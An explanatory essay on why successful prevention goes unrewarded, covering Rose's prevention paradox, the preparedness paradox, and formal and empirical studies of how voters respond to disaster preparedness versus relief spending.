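# Why prevention that works goes unrewarded: voters, organizations and AI risk

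## What invisible prevention is, and the different ideas called a "prevention paradox"

Prevention is anything people do before a disaster to make it less likely or less harmful. When it works, little or nothing happens, and those who paid for it may get no thanks, or may hear afterward that the danger was never real. In *The Prophet's Paradox*, an April 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that people blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, and asks how much credit the captain would have received for avoiding it.

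If the Titanic had slowed down on the night of April 14, 1912, its captain would probably have received very little credit. The ship would have reached New York some hours late, and passengers could have complained about the delay without knowing that it had saved them. The captain might not have known either. Liners of that period commonly kept their speed near ice and arrived safely, so one more safe arrival would have been weak evidence that slowing down had saved anyone. Arthur Rostron, captain of the Carpathia, became a hero that week for picking up about 700 survivors, and the US Congress later gave him a gold medal.

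Rostron's work was relief, the money and help that people receive after a disaster. Prevention comes earlier and takes two main forms. Mitigation means lasting measures that reduce damage, such as levees, building codes or a ship's watertight bulkheads. Preparedness means the plans, training, stockpiles and warnings that people set up in advance, such as lifeboat drills or a hospital's store of masks. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, who study American elections, instead use "preparedness" for all prevention.

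A non-event is a feared disaster that did not occur, either because prevention stopped it or because the danger was small all along. To tell which, one needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the preventive action. Nobody can observe this directly, but a comparison group can sometimes provide an estimate. In a vaccine trial, half the volunteers get a dummy injection, and their illnesses show roughly what would have happened to the other half without the vaccine. There is no such comparison group for a ship that misses an iceberg or a country that gets through a crisis.

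People use "prevention paradox" for more than one idea, which makes the subject harder to discuss. Geoffrey Rose's original paradox is about how small a share of the benefit each person gets, while the preparedness paradox is about misjudging the danger. People also confuse both with the self-defeating prophecy, a warning that prevents what it predicts.

### Rose's prevention paradox

Rose, a British epidemiologist, described the paradox in 1981 in an article about heart disease. He observed that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. The reason is arithmetical. Suppose a million people each have a 1% risk of some disease, another 50,000 each have a 10% risk, and a preventive measure would halve the risk in either group.

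| | Low-risk group | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Risk for each person | 1% | 10% |
| Cases without the measure | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cases the measure prevents | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| People taking part for each case prevented | 200 | 20 |

The low-risk group produces twice as many cases because it is so large. Halving its risk prevents 5,000 cases, as many as eliminating the disease in the high-risk group would. But the measure only lowers each low-risk person's risk from 1% to 0.5%. Of the million who take part, 990,000 would never have fallen ill, 5,000 fall ill anyway, and 5,000, or one in 200, avoid the disease because of the measure. Medical researchers call the last row of the table the "number needed to treat", which *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* connects with Rose's argument.

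Real diseases often follow this pattern. Rose illustrated it with Down's syndrome. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half the cases, while mothers aged 40 and over accounted for only 13%. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed a population sample for 29 years and found the same pattern in dementia. They concluded that most future cases will come from people at normal risk. Most of the people at high risk did not develop dementia during the study.

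Support for the measure may be weak even if everyone in the example accepts that the disease is serious and that the measure works, because each person pays a cost they can see for a benefit they probably will not get. Say the measure costs each person in the low-risk group $50, and a case of the disease does $20,000 of harm. Halving a 1% risk is then worth $100 on average to each participant. But 995,000 of them have spent $50 and got no benefit, and the 5,000 who did benefit do not know who they are. In The Conversation's *The rule of rescue*, Australian public health researcher Simon Chapman writes that everyone who needs treatment has a name and nearly always a family, but that he cannot name one person who will certainly benefit from a preventive policy.

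Even experts sometimes apply the idea inconsistently. The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, recalls a talk in which a prominent epidemiologist praised Rose's case for reducing small risks across large numbers of people. Afterward the speaker complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway, and asked why anyone bothered with people like that instead of boy-racers. John does not think this is plain irrationality, because people have moral reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to improve the health of the whole population, and these reasons can conflict.

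Reluctance can also be justified, because when the benefit to each person is small, a small side effect is enough to cancel it. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused only about one fatal complication per thousand people a year. Rose thought advocates should have to prove the safety of measures like this, which add something new to people's lives rather than just remove a harmful exposure.

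### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of judging a danger to have been small because successful prevention kept the harm small. For example, a critic of Tabarrok's writing on pandemics said the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer were exaggerated, since the predicted disaster never came. Tabarrok replied that one reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

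Suppose an observer thinks a danger is equally likely to be serious or negligible. If it is serious, the chance of disaster is 90% without precautions and 10% with them. If it is negligible, there is no chance of disaster. People take precautions, and no disaster follows. How likely is it now that the danger was serious?

Suppose someone remembers the precautions. Beforehand, there was a 45% chance that the danger was serious and the precautions would hold it off, and a 50% chance that it was negligible, so they should now put the chance that it was serious at 45 out of 95, or about 47%. The quiet outcome was likely either way, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Someone who forgets the precautions thinks a serious danger had only a one in ten chance of ending quietly. For them, the chance that the danger was serious and still ended quietly was 5%, against the same 50% for a negligible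 danger. Their answer is therefore 5 out of 55, or about 9%, and this drop from 47% to 9% is the preparedness paradox.

A quiet outcome does not prove that the people who took the precautions were right, either, and those who call a non-event a false alarm are sometimes correct. Judging a given case takes evidence from elsewhere, such as places that faced the same danger and did less about it. As the philosopher Maarten Boudry pointed out in the title of *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, written in the spring of 2020, the better prevention works, the less people learn about the threat.

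The preparedness paradox and Rose's paradox call for different remedies. Someone who doubts that the danger was real needs evidence about what would have happened without prevention. That evidence will not persuade someone who already believes in the danger but finds the personal benefit too small for the trouble. A cheaper or easier measure might help that person, as might one that friends and neighbors have already adopted. Rose expected social approval to motivate people more than the prospect of slightly better health next year.

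### The self-defeating prophecy

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that causes people to act in ways that prevent it from coming true. In the biblical book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. People have described the year 2000 computer problem in similar terms, because fear of mass failures led companies and governments to make repairs to prevent them.

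The term describes what a warning does to events, not how people later judge the warning, so the effect can occur without the preparedness paradox. If a health ministry forecasts 10,000 deaths unless people get vaccinated, and people get vaccinated, the forecast has defeated itself, but the public may understand why. The preparedness paradox can also occur without a warning. If good sewers keep cholera out of a city for a century, residents can come to think the disease was never much of a threat to them, even if no one ever forecast an outbreak.

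Most serious warnings are predictions of what will happen if we do nothing, but people forget that condition. When a warning leads to action that works, they might remember a forecast of 10,000 deaths and see a count of a few hundred. Tabarrok calls the result the prophet's paradox: the more people believe the prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterward. On this account, one successful warning can make the next one harder to act on, because the public remembers the first as an overreaction.

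### How one name came to cover several ideas

The looser use of "prevention paradox" is older than COVID-19. Chapman wrote in the medical journal BMJ in 1996 that the paradox of prevention is that it "succeeds when nothing happens", a line he quotes again in The Conversation. In Sydney University Press's *The paradox of prevention*, he imagines a television series about prevention to rival the hospital dramas. It would invite viewers to tune in next week to see whether Betty's blood pressure is still down.

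The pandemic brought this sense to a much larger audience. In April 2020 the virologist Christian Drosten, the German government's go-to expert on the virus, spoke to the science journalist Laura Spinney for the Guardian (*Christian Drosten*, 2020). In a remark reprinted by CodeBlue, a Malaysian health news site, he said that "what I call the 'prevention paradox' has set in" and that people were now claiming "we overreacted". Drosten was using Rose's term for the preparedness paradox. Within a month the New York Times had discussed the phrase in the same sense, as *Coronavirus shutdown protest in Germany* (2020) records, and Munshi (2020) had repeated Drosten's explanation in *The prevention paradox*, a column in South Africa's Financial Mail.

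Academic authors did much the same. Sturmberg, Tsasis and Hoemeke (2020), in *COVID-19*, wrote that people undervalue or resent the benefits of prevention because those benefits are hidden, and called this "a modern-day example of Rose's prevention paradox". Lewis and Erren, in a letter the same year, stayed closer to Rose's meaning, using the term for measures whose benefits individuals may not notice but which make a huge difference across a population. They then immediately raised the worry that the public would think scientists were crying wolf. The Maclean's piece *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention* used the phrase more broadly, for nearly every obstacle to prevention, including delayed rewards and benefits that go to someone other than the person who paid.

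The two ideas are easy to confuse because both appear in Rose's work, though he named only one. He remarked that doctors who practice prevention have few grateful patients, since their success is a non-event. In an epidemic, both ideas can also apply to the same person. A healthy 25-year-old whose workplace has closed gains little personally from the closure, which is Rose's point, and may also look at half-empty hospitals and decide that the virus was never dangerous. That person might well give both as reasons for being angry.

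### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have used several methods to study how often prevention goes unrewarded and for which of these reasons. With formal models, they can show that even voters who reason well might fail to reward prevention, given certain assumptions, but not how often this happens. Election returns record the choices of people who pay taxes and face floods, but researchers have to guess at the motives. A voter who gave no credit for a levee may never have heard of it. Survey respondents do know about the levee, because the interviewer has just described it, but they give up nothing by saying they prefer it. Experimenters can isolate causes by changing one thing at a time, but usually with imaginary disasters and low stakes. Studies of companies follow actual managers for years, but only in a handful of firms. Case histories show how people came to reinterpret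 a real non-event, but the historian has to estimate what would have happened without prevention, often from countries or organizations that prepared less.

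## Formal models: why even rational voters may leave prevention unrewarded

The two observers in the earlier example, who both started out giving a threat a 50% chance of being real, revised that figure with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. For a non-event it is:

P(threat was real | no disaster) = P(real) × P(no disaster | real) ÷ P(no disaster)

The observer who remembered the precautions ended at about 47%, and the one who forgot them at about 9%.

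These beliefs affect whether people will pay for prevention again. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 billion, the precautions cost $200 million a year, and, if the threat is real, they cut the chance of disaster by 80 percentage points. The observer who thinks there is a 47% chance that the threat is real expects the precautions to prevent about $380 million in losses next year and would keep them. The observer who puts that chance at 9% expects them to prevent only about $73 million and would cancel them.

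Careful observers can also end up canceling precautions that they need. Each quiet year is slight evidence that the threat was never real. After twelve quiet years, an observer who always takes the precautions into account puts the chance that the threat is real at 22%. The precautions then seem to save about $176 million a year, which is less than they cost. Yet if the threat is real and the precautions stay in place, there is a 28% chance of getting through twelve years without a disaster.

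Even voters who believe the threat was real may not reward whoever dealt with it, because an election decides who will govern next. A voter can agree that the city needed a levee and still not know whether the mayor who built it would do a better job than the challenger.

### Voters who learn only from disasters

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) uses hurricanes to show how little voters may learn in a calm year. Suppose good politicians prepare for hurricanes and bad ones do not, and voters cannot tell which they have until a hurricane arrives. If voters start out thinking the incumbent is probably better than the challenger, they re-elect every incumbent in a calm year, prepared or not. After a hurricane, they re-elect only those who prepared. A researcher would find that hurricanes reduce incumbents' votes, and might conclude that voters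 irrationally blame politicians for the weather.

If voters start out preferring the challenger, the pattern reverses. Even a well-prepared incumbent loses in a calm year, and only a hurricane gives that incumbent a chance to change voters' minds.

Earlier researchers had argued that a storm should make no difference to rational voters. Their reasoning works if the result that voters experience is

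g = θ − ω + ε

where θ is the politician's competence, ω is the severity of the disaster and ε is luck. Voters can see how bad the storm was, so they add ω back and judge the politician on what remains. But this formula assumes that a storm does the same damage under a good politician as under a bad one. If good politicians limit the damage, a severe storm widens the gap between them and voters learn more from it. Some disasters narrow the gap instead. A politician who is good at attracting investment may look no better than anyone else after an earthquake that scares all the investors away.

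Politicians in this model are either good or bad at preparing, and they do not decide how much to spend on it. The model can therefore explain why preparation earns no credit in a calm year, but not how much preparation a politician worried about re-election would choose.

### Suspicion of politicians who spend more

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models how politicians decide what to spend on disaster prevention. Voters in the model are fully rational but do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the public, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

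A simplified example shows how voters could reasonably replace a mayor who builds a needed levee. Imagine 100 mayors whose cities all need one. Eighty are public-spirited and 20 are corrupt, taking favors from building contractors, but voters cannot tell which are which. Four of the public-spirited mayors build the levee, and so do ten of the corrupt ones, who value the contractors' favors more than another term. Of the 14 mayors who build, 10 (71%) are corrupt. A challenger from the same pool has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so voters replace the mayors who built. They lose nothing by doing so, because the levee is already there by election day.

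The other 86 mayors do not build, and only 10 of them (about 12%) are corrupt. Voters keep them in office even though they know their cities still need levees. Public-spirited mayors see that voters remove those who build, so they choose not to. Most builders therefore continue to be corrupt, and voters are right to suspect them.

Voters may be less suspicious of relief than of prevention, because after a flood everyone can see why the city needs money. Ashworth and colleagues note that in a 2014 version of Gailmard and Patty's model, rational voters may reward politicians who provide relief but neglect prevention. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding, from election returns, that American voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending.

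Some experimental evidence suggests that people worry about leaders' motives. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes an experiment by Andrews and colleagues in which leaders could exaggerate to citizens. The experiment varied whether leaders gained personally when citizens paid too much for prevention. When they did, citizens trusted them less and contributed less. This supports the assumption that voters consider who profits, but not the stronger prediction that they will vote out an incumbent for spending more.

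### Politicians who know more than voters

A politician may also know more than voters about the danger itself. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) gives the example of the 2019 California wildfires, after which people demanded to know why the state had not done more controlled burning. If the state now burns aggressively and the fires do not return, people may complain that the burning was excessive and cost too much.

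In their model, a competent incumbent knows the actual probability of disaster, p′, while an incompetent one knows only the average, p. Voters do not know which kind they have. Prevention always works, but it costs as much as the average expected damage. Voters therefore want prevention only when p′ is above p.

If the incumbent does nothing, everyone finds out whether the danger was real, but if the incumbent acts, the truth stays hidden with probability y. For example, a floodgate may stop a flood so completely that nobody can tell whether the water would have reached the town. If a little water gets past, people can see that they needed the gate.

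#### Backward-looking voters

Backward-looking voters re-elect an incumbent whose decision seems right given what they know on election day. A competent incumbent who does nothing survives if there is no disaster, which has probability 1 − p′. One who acts survives if the danger turns out to have been real, or if the truth stays hidden and voters give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt. The probability of surviving is then p′(1 − y) + y. Setting the two equal gives the point at which the incumbent starts to act:

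p′ = (1 − y) ÷ (2 − y)

If voters always learn whether preventive action was needed, the incumbent acts when the risk of disaster is above 50%. If they learn this half the time, the threshold falls to 33%, and if they learn it one time in ten, to 9%. In this model, incumbents therefore do more prevention when its success is less visible, sometimes much more than voters want. Voters give the incumbent the benefit of the doubt because they know competent politicians act only when the risk is fairly high, so they treat action as evidence of danger.

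Voters who dislike paying for prevention, and so want action only against risks well above the average, may assume that an action with no visible result was unnecessary. The incumbent then waits to act until the risk reaches 1 ÷ (2 − y), which is 67% when the truth comes out half the time. So whether hidden success leads to too much prevention or too little can depend on what voters assume when they have no evidence.

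#### Forward-looking voters

Forward-looking voters also consider what a decision reveals about competence, and reject an incumbent who seems less likely to be competent than the challenger. Fishman and Klunover find that this approach, though it sounds more sensible, leads to worse policy.

Suppose a town faces a 10% chance of a flood in half of all terms of office and a 50% chance in the other half, for an average of 30%. A flood costs $100 million and preventing it costs $30 million. Half of all politicians are competent, and the truth comes out half the time. With backward-looking voters, competent incumbents act only in the high-risk terms. Under them, prevention and flood damage together cost the town an average of $20 million per term. Incompetent incumbents know only the 30% average, so they never act, and the town loses an average of $30 million per term.

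Now suppose voters look forward. Incompetent incumbents always do nothing, and competent ones do nothing in safe terms. An incumbent who did nothing therefore has a one in three chance of being competent, against one in two for the challenger, and loses. Incompetent incumbents would respond by always acting. But then acting would be a sign of incompetence, and voters would reject everyone who acted.

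The only stable outcomes are that all politicians always act or that none ever do. Either way, the town loses an average of $30 million per term and nobody uses what the competent politicians know. When nobody acts, voters would take any preventive measure as a sign of incompetence. A politician who knows that the chance of a flood is 50% still does nothing, because acting would mean certain defeat.

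Backward-looking voters get better policy in Fishman and Klunover's model partly because of how the model sets the cost of prevention. At that cost, voters are indifferent between always acting and never acting, so a politician who uses private information can only improve on both. If voters think prevention is worth more or less than it costs, backward-looking voters could get either better or worse policy.

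### Work that is hard to see or measure

In Fishman and Klunover's model, voters know whether the incumbent acted. In Mani and Mukand's *Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (2007), voters see results but not how the government divided its resources. Mani and Mukand call a public good less visible if voters can learn less about the government's competence from the good's results. This can happen because the results are hard to observe or because many other things affect them. Literacy rates, for example, are easy to look up, but they also depend on parents and teachers.

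For each of two goods, a and b, the result is

z = τ + e + ε

where τ is the government's ability, e is the resources it puts in and ε is random noise. Voters judge ability from both results and give more weight to the less noisy one. A government that wants to look able therefore divides its resources so that

h_a ÷ h_b = C_a ÷ C_b

Here h is the precision of each result, meaning one divided by the variance of its noise, and C_a and C_b are the marginal costs of putting more into each good. The government spends more on a good the more clearly its results show ability. If the noise in good b's results has four times the variance of the noise in good a's, and the marginal cost of each good rises in proportion to what the government puts into it, good a gets four times the resources.

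The condition does not include the value voters place on each good, so the government would favor good a even if voters got no benefit from it. A planner who cared only about voters' welfare would replace h_a and h_b with those values. Voters expect the government's bias and allow for it, so they are not fooled. But if a government stopped favoring good a, voters would think it less able than it was.

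Prevention can be on either side of this divide. Mani and Mukand's main example of a highly visible good is preventing famine. Famine deaths come all at once and in one place, so a government that fails to prevent them is easy to blame. Chronic malnutrition kills many more people, but the deaths are scattered. Since independence, India has been very successful at preventing famines but has a poor record on everyday hunger, and Mani and Mukand argue that the two are connected.

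More democracy does not automatically correct the bias toward visible goods. Mani and Mukand model more democracy as a higher chance that the government will face an election, which makes the government work harder overall but also gives it more reason to favor visible goods. In an extended version of the model, the gap between more and less visible goods grows as democracy rises to an intermediate level, then shrinks as democracy rises further. Mani and Mukand cite a cross-country study by Gauri and Khaleghian that found lower immunization coverage in democracies than in autocracies.

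In the extended version, low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If voters expect the government to make little effort on sanitation, they attribute a good result to luck, so the government has little reason to try. Mani and Mukand suggest that public campaigns could raise these expectations.

#### Employees with two jobs to do

Employers face a similar problem when part of a job is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss production workers who must both make goods and maintain their machines. An employer can count the goods, but poor maintenance may not show up until much later. Workers paid by the piece may therefore neglect the machines.

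The condition behind this is

α_i = C_i(t)

where α_i is the extra pay for one more unit of measured performance on task i, and C_i(t) is what a little more effort on that task costs the worker, given all the effort t they are already making. In words, workers put effort into each task until the next bit of it costs them as much as it earns. Nobody can measure maintenance, so its α is zero. If an hour on either task is equally tiring, any bonus for output makes an hour of maintenance a waste of the worker's time.

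The best policy may therefore be to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and do not mind how they divide it between tasks, so the employer can ask them to look after the machines. They prove that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if the worker does not mind risk. Where the two tasks compete less directly, a bonus for output can make sense, but it should be smaller the more the unmeasured task is worth.

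Elections offer no equivalent of a fixed wage. As Mani and Mukand point out, the winner takes everything, so an incumbent always has a strong incentive to concentrate on what voters can judge. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A government could do something like this by giving levee maintenance to an agency whose staff do not run for office.

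### How to tell these explanations apart from short-sightedness

In the models, voters can fail to reward prevention because they know too little about it or don't trust the politician responsible, so better information or more trust should change how they vote. A simpler explanation is that voters are short-sighted and care much more about costs today than about damage years from now. Such voters would ignore a levee even if they knew all about it and trusted the mayor who built it.

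| Explanation | What should help prevention earn votes | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted voters | Benefits that arrive before the next election | Compare measures that pay off quickly with measures that take decades |
| Ashworth and colleagues | A disaster that tests the preparations | Compare well-prepared and badly prepared incumbents after similar storms |
| Gailmard and Patty | Assurance that the politician is not profiting | Vary who gains from the same spending |
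| Fishman and Klunover, with voters who dislike the cost | Signs that the danger was real | Compare floodgates that visibly held back water with ones that left no trace |
| Mani and Mukand | Results that voters can trace to the government | Publish clear local results in some places and not in others |

Researchers also need to know how voters rated the candidates before a disaster. If storms give voters more information about competence, storms should hurt incumbents who were ahead and help those who were behind. Voters who blame whoever is in office would punish both groups. A study that averages the two groups could find no effect even though storms changed many votes.

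Surveys that ask whether people want more prevention can only partly test these explanations. If most people clearly say yes, that is evidence against short-sightedness, but it fits most of the models, in which voters may want prevention and still not reward it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that even Americans who distrusted the government supported spending on prevention. This is some evidence against the idea that suspicion is the main obstacle. But the voters in Gailmard and Patty's model also want more prevention, and they distrust the motive of the particular politician who provides it.

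A better test is whether voters reward a candidate for prevention they know about. Gilens and colleagues found that their respondents did, and that they rewarded prevention more than relief. They suggest that prevention earns few votes in real elections because voters rarely hear about the spending, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. But the candidates were hypothetical, so respondents may have had little reason to wonder whether one of them was getting favors from a contractor.

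None of these tests would show whether people forget the precautions altogether, as the observer at 9% did. To find out, researchers could ask people how serious a threat is before and after a quiet season, and remind only half of them what the government did about it. If forgetting is the problem, the people who get the reminder should hardly change their minds, while the others should become much less worried.

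## Election returns: what voters reward before and after disasters

Political scientists who say that voters ignore prevention usually cite Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). The paper compared federal disaster spending with the vote in nearly every US county at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, which is Healy and Malhotra's term for all prevention.

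Natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year from 1985 to 2004, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on preparedness. Before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 on relief and $0.53 on preparedness, excluding grants to fire departments that had more to do with terrorism. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the gap grew partly because of public criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Critics had focused on the government's failures to help victims after the disasters.

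### Comparing each county with itself

Counties that get a lot of relief differ from other counties in many ways that affect how people vote, so a simple comparison between them would be misleading. Healy and Malhotra instead estimated this equation:

IncumVote_ct = α + γ_c + η_t + λX_ct + β₁Damage_ct + β₂Relief_ct + β₃Preparedness_ct + β₄IncumVote_c(t−1) + u_ct

Here c is the county and t is the election. IncumVote is the president's party's percentage of the vote, and the β₄ term is that party's percentage in the same county four years earlier. X stands for other local conditions, such as unemployment, which made little difference to the results, and u is what the equation leaves unexplained. Damage, relief and preparedness are each the natural logarithm of one plus the dollars per person over the three years before the election. On this scale, an increase from $1 to $10 a person counts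 the same as one from $10 to about $60.

The county fixed effect, γ_c, is a separate constant for each county that accounts for anything that stays the same from one election to the next, such as being on a flood plain. The year fixed effect, η_t, is a constant for each election that accounts for anything that affects the whole country, such as a recession. Suppose a county usually gives the president's party 50% of the vote, but gives it 54% in a year when the party does 3 points better than usual nationwide. The fixed effects leave 1 point unexplained. If counties tend to have these extra points in elections when they have received more relief than usual, β₂ will be positive.

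Fixed effects do not control for causes specific to one county in one election. A president might send a county both relief and campaign visits, and the estimated effect of relief would then include votes won by the visits. Politics did affect where relief went. A county received about 1.8% more relief for each extra point the president's party had won there at the previous election, while preparedness spending showed no such pattern. Controlling for the previous vote removes some of this problem, but perhaps not all.

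### What relief and preparedness earned

Healy and Malhotra put β₂, the reward for relief, at 0.454. By this estimate, raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party 0.77 percentage points in that county:

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77

They also calculated a price of about $27,000 per vote. Raising relief by 1% over a four-year term cost about $122 million and gained about 0.0045 percentage points, or 4,500 votes when 100 million people vote. The true price may be higher, because this calculation applies the gain to every voter in the country. In more than half of the cases in the data, the county had received no relief, so a 1% increase would add nothing there.

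For preparedness, the estimate of β₃ is −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is

−0.136 ± 1.96 × 0.104, or −0.34 to 0.07

The interval includes zero and its upper end is far below 0.454, so the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Even at the top of the interval, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 a person would gain the president's party only about 0.12 points. The estimate is a weaker guide to how voters might reward a very large program, because average preparedness spending stayed below $2 a person in all five periods.

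Because the equation holds damage constant, its estimate would leave out any votes that preparedness won by reducing damage. There were probably few such votes, since damage had no clear effect on the vote. Voters did not significantly reward state governors for the federal money either. In Senate elections, the estimates for preparedness were close to zero but too imprecise for a firm conclusion.

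### What a dollar of preparedness was worth

Voters would be right to ignore preparedness if it did not work. Healy and Malhotra tested whether it did by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election periods, again using fixed effects. Spending 1% more was associated with 0.105% less damage.

Damage averaged $47.0 billion in each of the last three election periods, and preparedness spending over two periods averaged $670 million. The saving per dollar follows from these figures:

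- Cost of 1% more preparedness: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million
- Damage prevented: 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million
- Damage prevented per dollar: $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

This covers only one election period, and a levee goes on working after that. Later savings are worth less today, because the government could have invested the money elsewhere and because levees wear out. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, which over four years come to about 17% and 26%. Each period's saving is therefore worth the previous one's divided by 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. The $7.37 becomes $5.00 in the first period, $3.39 in the second and so on, and the whole series adds up to about $15:

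$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The figure is rough because the 0.105 estimate has a standard error of 0.042. The 95% interval runs from about $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one period and from about $3 to $27 for the total, so preparedness saves more than it costs even at the low end.

Healy and Malhotra also warn that this is an average, and that the next dollar would probably save less. Suppose a state builds three levees for $1 million each, starting with the most urgent, and they prevent $30 million, $12 million and $3 million of damage. The average saving is $15 per dollar, but a fourth levee might save only $2 million. With that caveat, they estimate that spending another $1 per person on preparedness in the 2000 election period, about $291 million, would have left the public about $4 billion better off. If voters had rewarded preparedness as they rewarded relief, that extra spending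 would have won the president's party about 0.22 points.

### Private payments and public works

Relief and preparedness spending differ in more than timing, which complicates the usual interpretation of these results, that voters reward relief and ignore prevention. Most of the relief money went to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, and nearly all the rest paid for things that a whole community shares, such as flood control. Healy and Malhotra therefore separated money for individuals from other spending in both categories and estimated how much voters rewarded each part.

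| Spending | Estimated reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | 0.519 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| Collective relief | −0.051 | −0.36 to 0.26 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.110 | −1.12 to 0.90 |
| Collective preparedness | −0.101 | −0.27 to 0.07 |

Only direct payments clearly won votes. Recipients keep the whole payment, while taxpayers across the country share the cost. Clearing debris after a storm, a form of collective relief, happens soon after the disaster and in plain view, but its estimated reward is about zero and not clearly different from that of collective preparedness. Preparedness may therefore go unrewarded for reasons other than coming too early or having effects nobody can see. The well-known finding that voters reward relief but not prevention may partly reflect a difference between private payments and public goods.

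Attribution might also explain the result for collective relief. FEMA gives the money for debris removal to state and local governments, so residents may credit the mayor, whose trucks they see, rather than the president. The confidence interval also includes a modest reward, up to about half of what direct payments earned.

The table cannot show how voters would respond to prevention spending that went to them personally, such as a grant to strengthen their own roof. There was so little of this spending that the interval includes both a large penalty and a reward bigger than the one for relief. Healy and Malhotra write that voters "appear not to value preparedness spending under any circumstances". The estimate is too imprecise to support that claim, though they also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the estimate.

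### Other explanations Healy and Malhotra tested

Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness spending even on projects that started and finished within one presidential term, which made up about 45% of that spending. The researchers looked at these projects separately because voters might ignore prevention when they cannot tell which president paid for it, as when a flood control project begins under one president and finishes under another.

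Healy and Malhotra found much the same results when they counted only spending in the year before the election as when they counted spending over three years. This is evidence that voters do not simply forget, but they may still care little about damage that is years away. Healy and Malhotra use "myopic" to mean that voters are unwilling to spend money before a disaster, and the test does not explain this unwillingness.

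Healy and Malhotra found no level of spending above which preparedness began to win votes, which suggests that the problem is not just that voters notice only big projects. However, they had no data on news coverage, and a large drainage project can get less coverage than a small relief effort. They also did not test whether voters fail to work out how much worse a disaster would have been without the spending.

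If voters learn who prepared well only when a disaster arrives, as in the model by Ashworth and colleagues, preparedness spending from an earlier term should have won votes in counties that later suffered heavy damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated this effect and found none. But the test is weak, because the White House had changed parties in two of the four elections for which they could make the comparison. In 1996, for example, voters would have been rewarding Bill Clinton for levees paid for under George H. W. Bush.

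None of these tests found a reward for prevention spending, which also fits Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters suspect the motives of politicians who spend more on prevention. County-level returns cannot show whether voters were suspicious or had not heard of the spending.

#### When a disaster elsewhere makes the danger vivid

Voters sometimes choose to pay for prevention. In January 2005, California's water department warned of a flood crisis, and experts called the levees of the Central Valley a time bomb. Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californians voting on Proposition 1E approved it, a $4.1 billion bond for flood control that included $3 billion for levees in the Central Valley. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted for it, although most of the work would be done far away. Gilens and colleagues also found that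 election results were consistent with the support for prevention in their surveys. But Californians were voting on a bond measure, so the result doesn't show whether voters reward politicians who build levees.

The concern after Katrina may not have lasted. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra take this as a sign that even Katrina raised interest in preparedness only temporarily. The drop looks larger than it was because the first figure counts the top two priorities and the second counts only one. Some residents may also have worried less because engineers had repaired the levees.

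### How long voters remember relief

German voters rewarded relief much more. In August 2002, the Elbe and its tributaries flooded about a month before a national election that most people expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. The government sent about 45,000 soldiers to strengthen dams and evacuate residents, immediately paid €500 per person and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude* (2011), measured the effect on the vote in the country's 299 electoral districts, 29 of which the flood had affected.

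The study estimated the effect of the flood response using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Between 1998 and 2002, the Social Democrats lost about 3 points in the unaffected districts and gained about 4 in the affected ones. The difference is 7.1 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 7.9.

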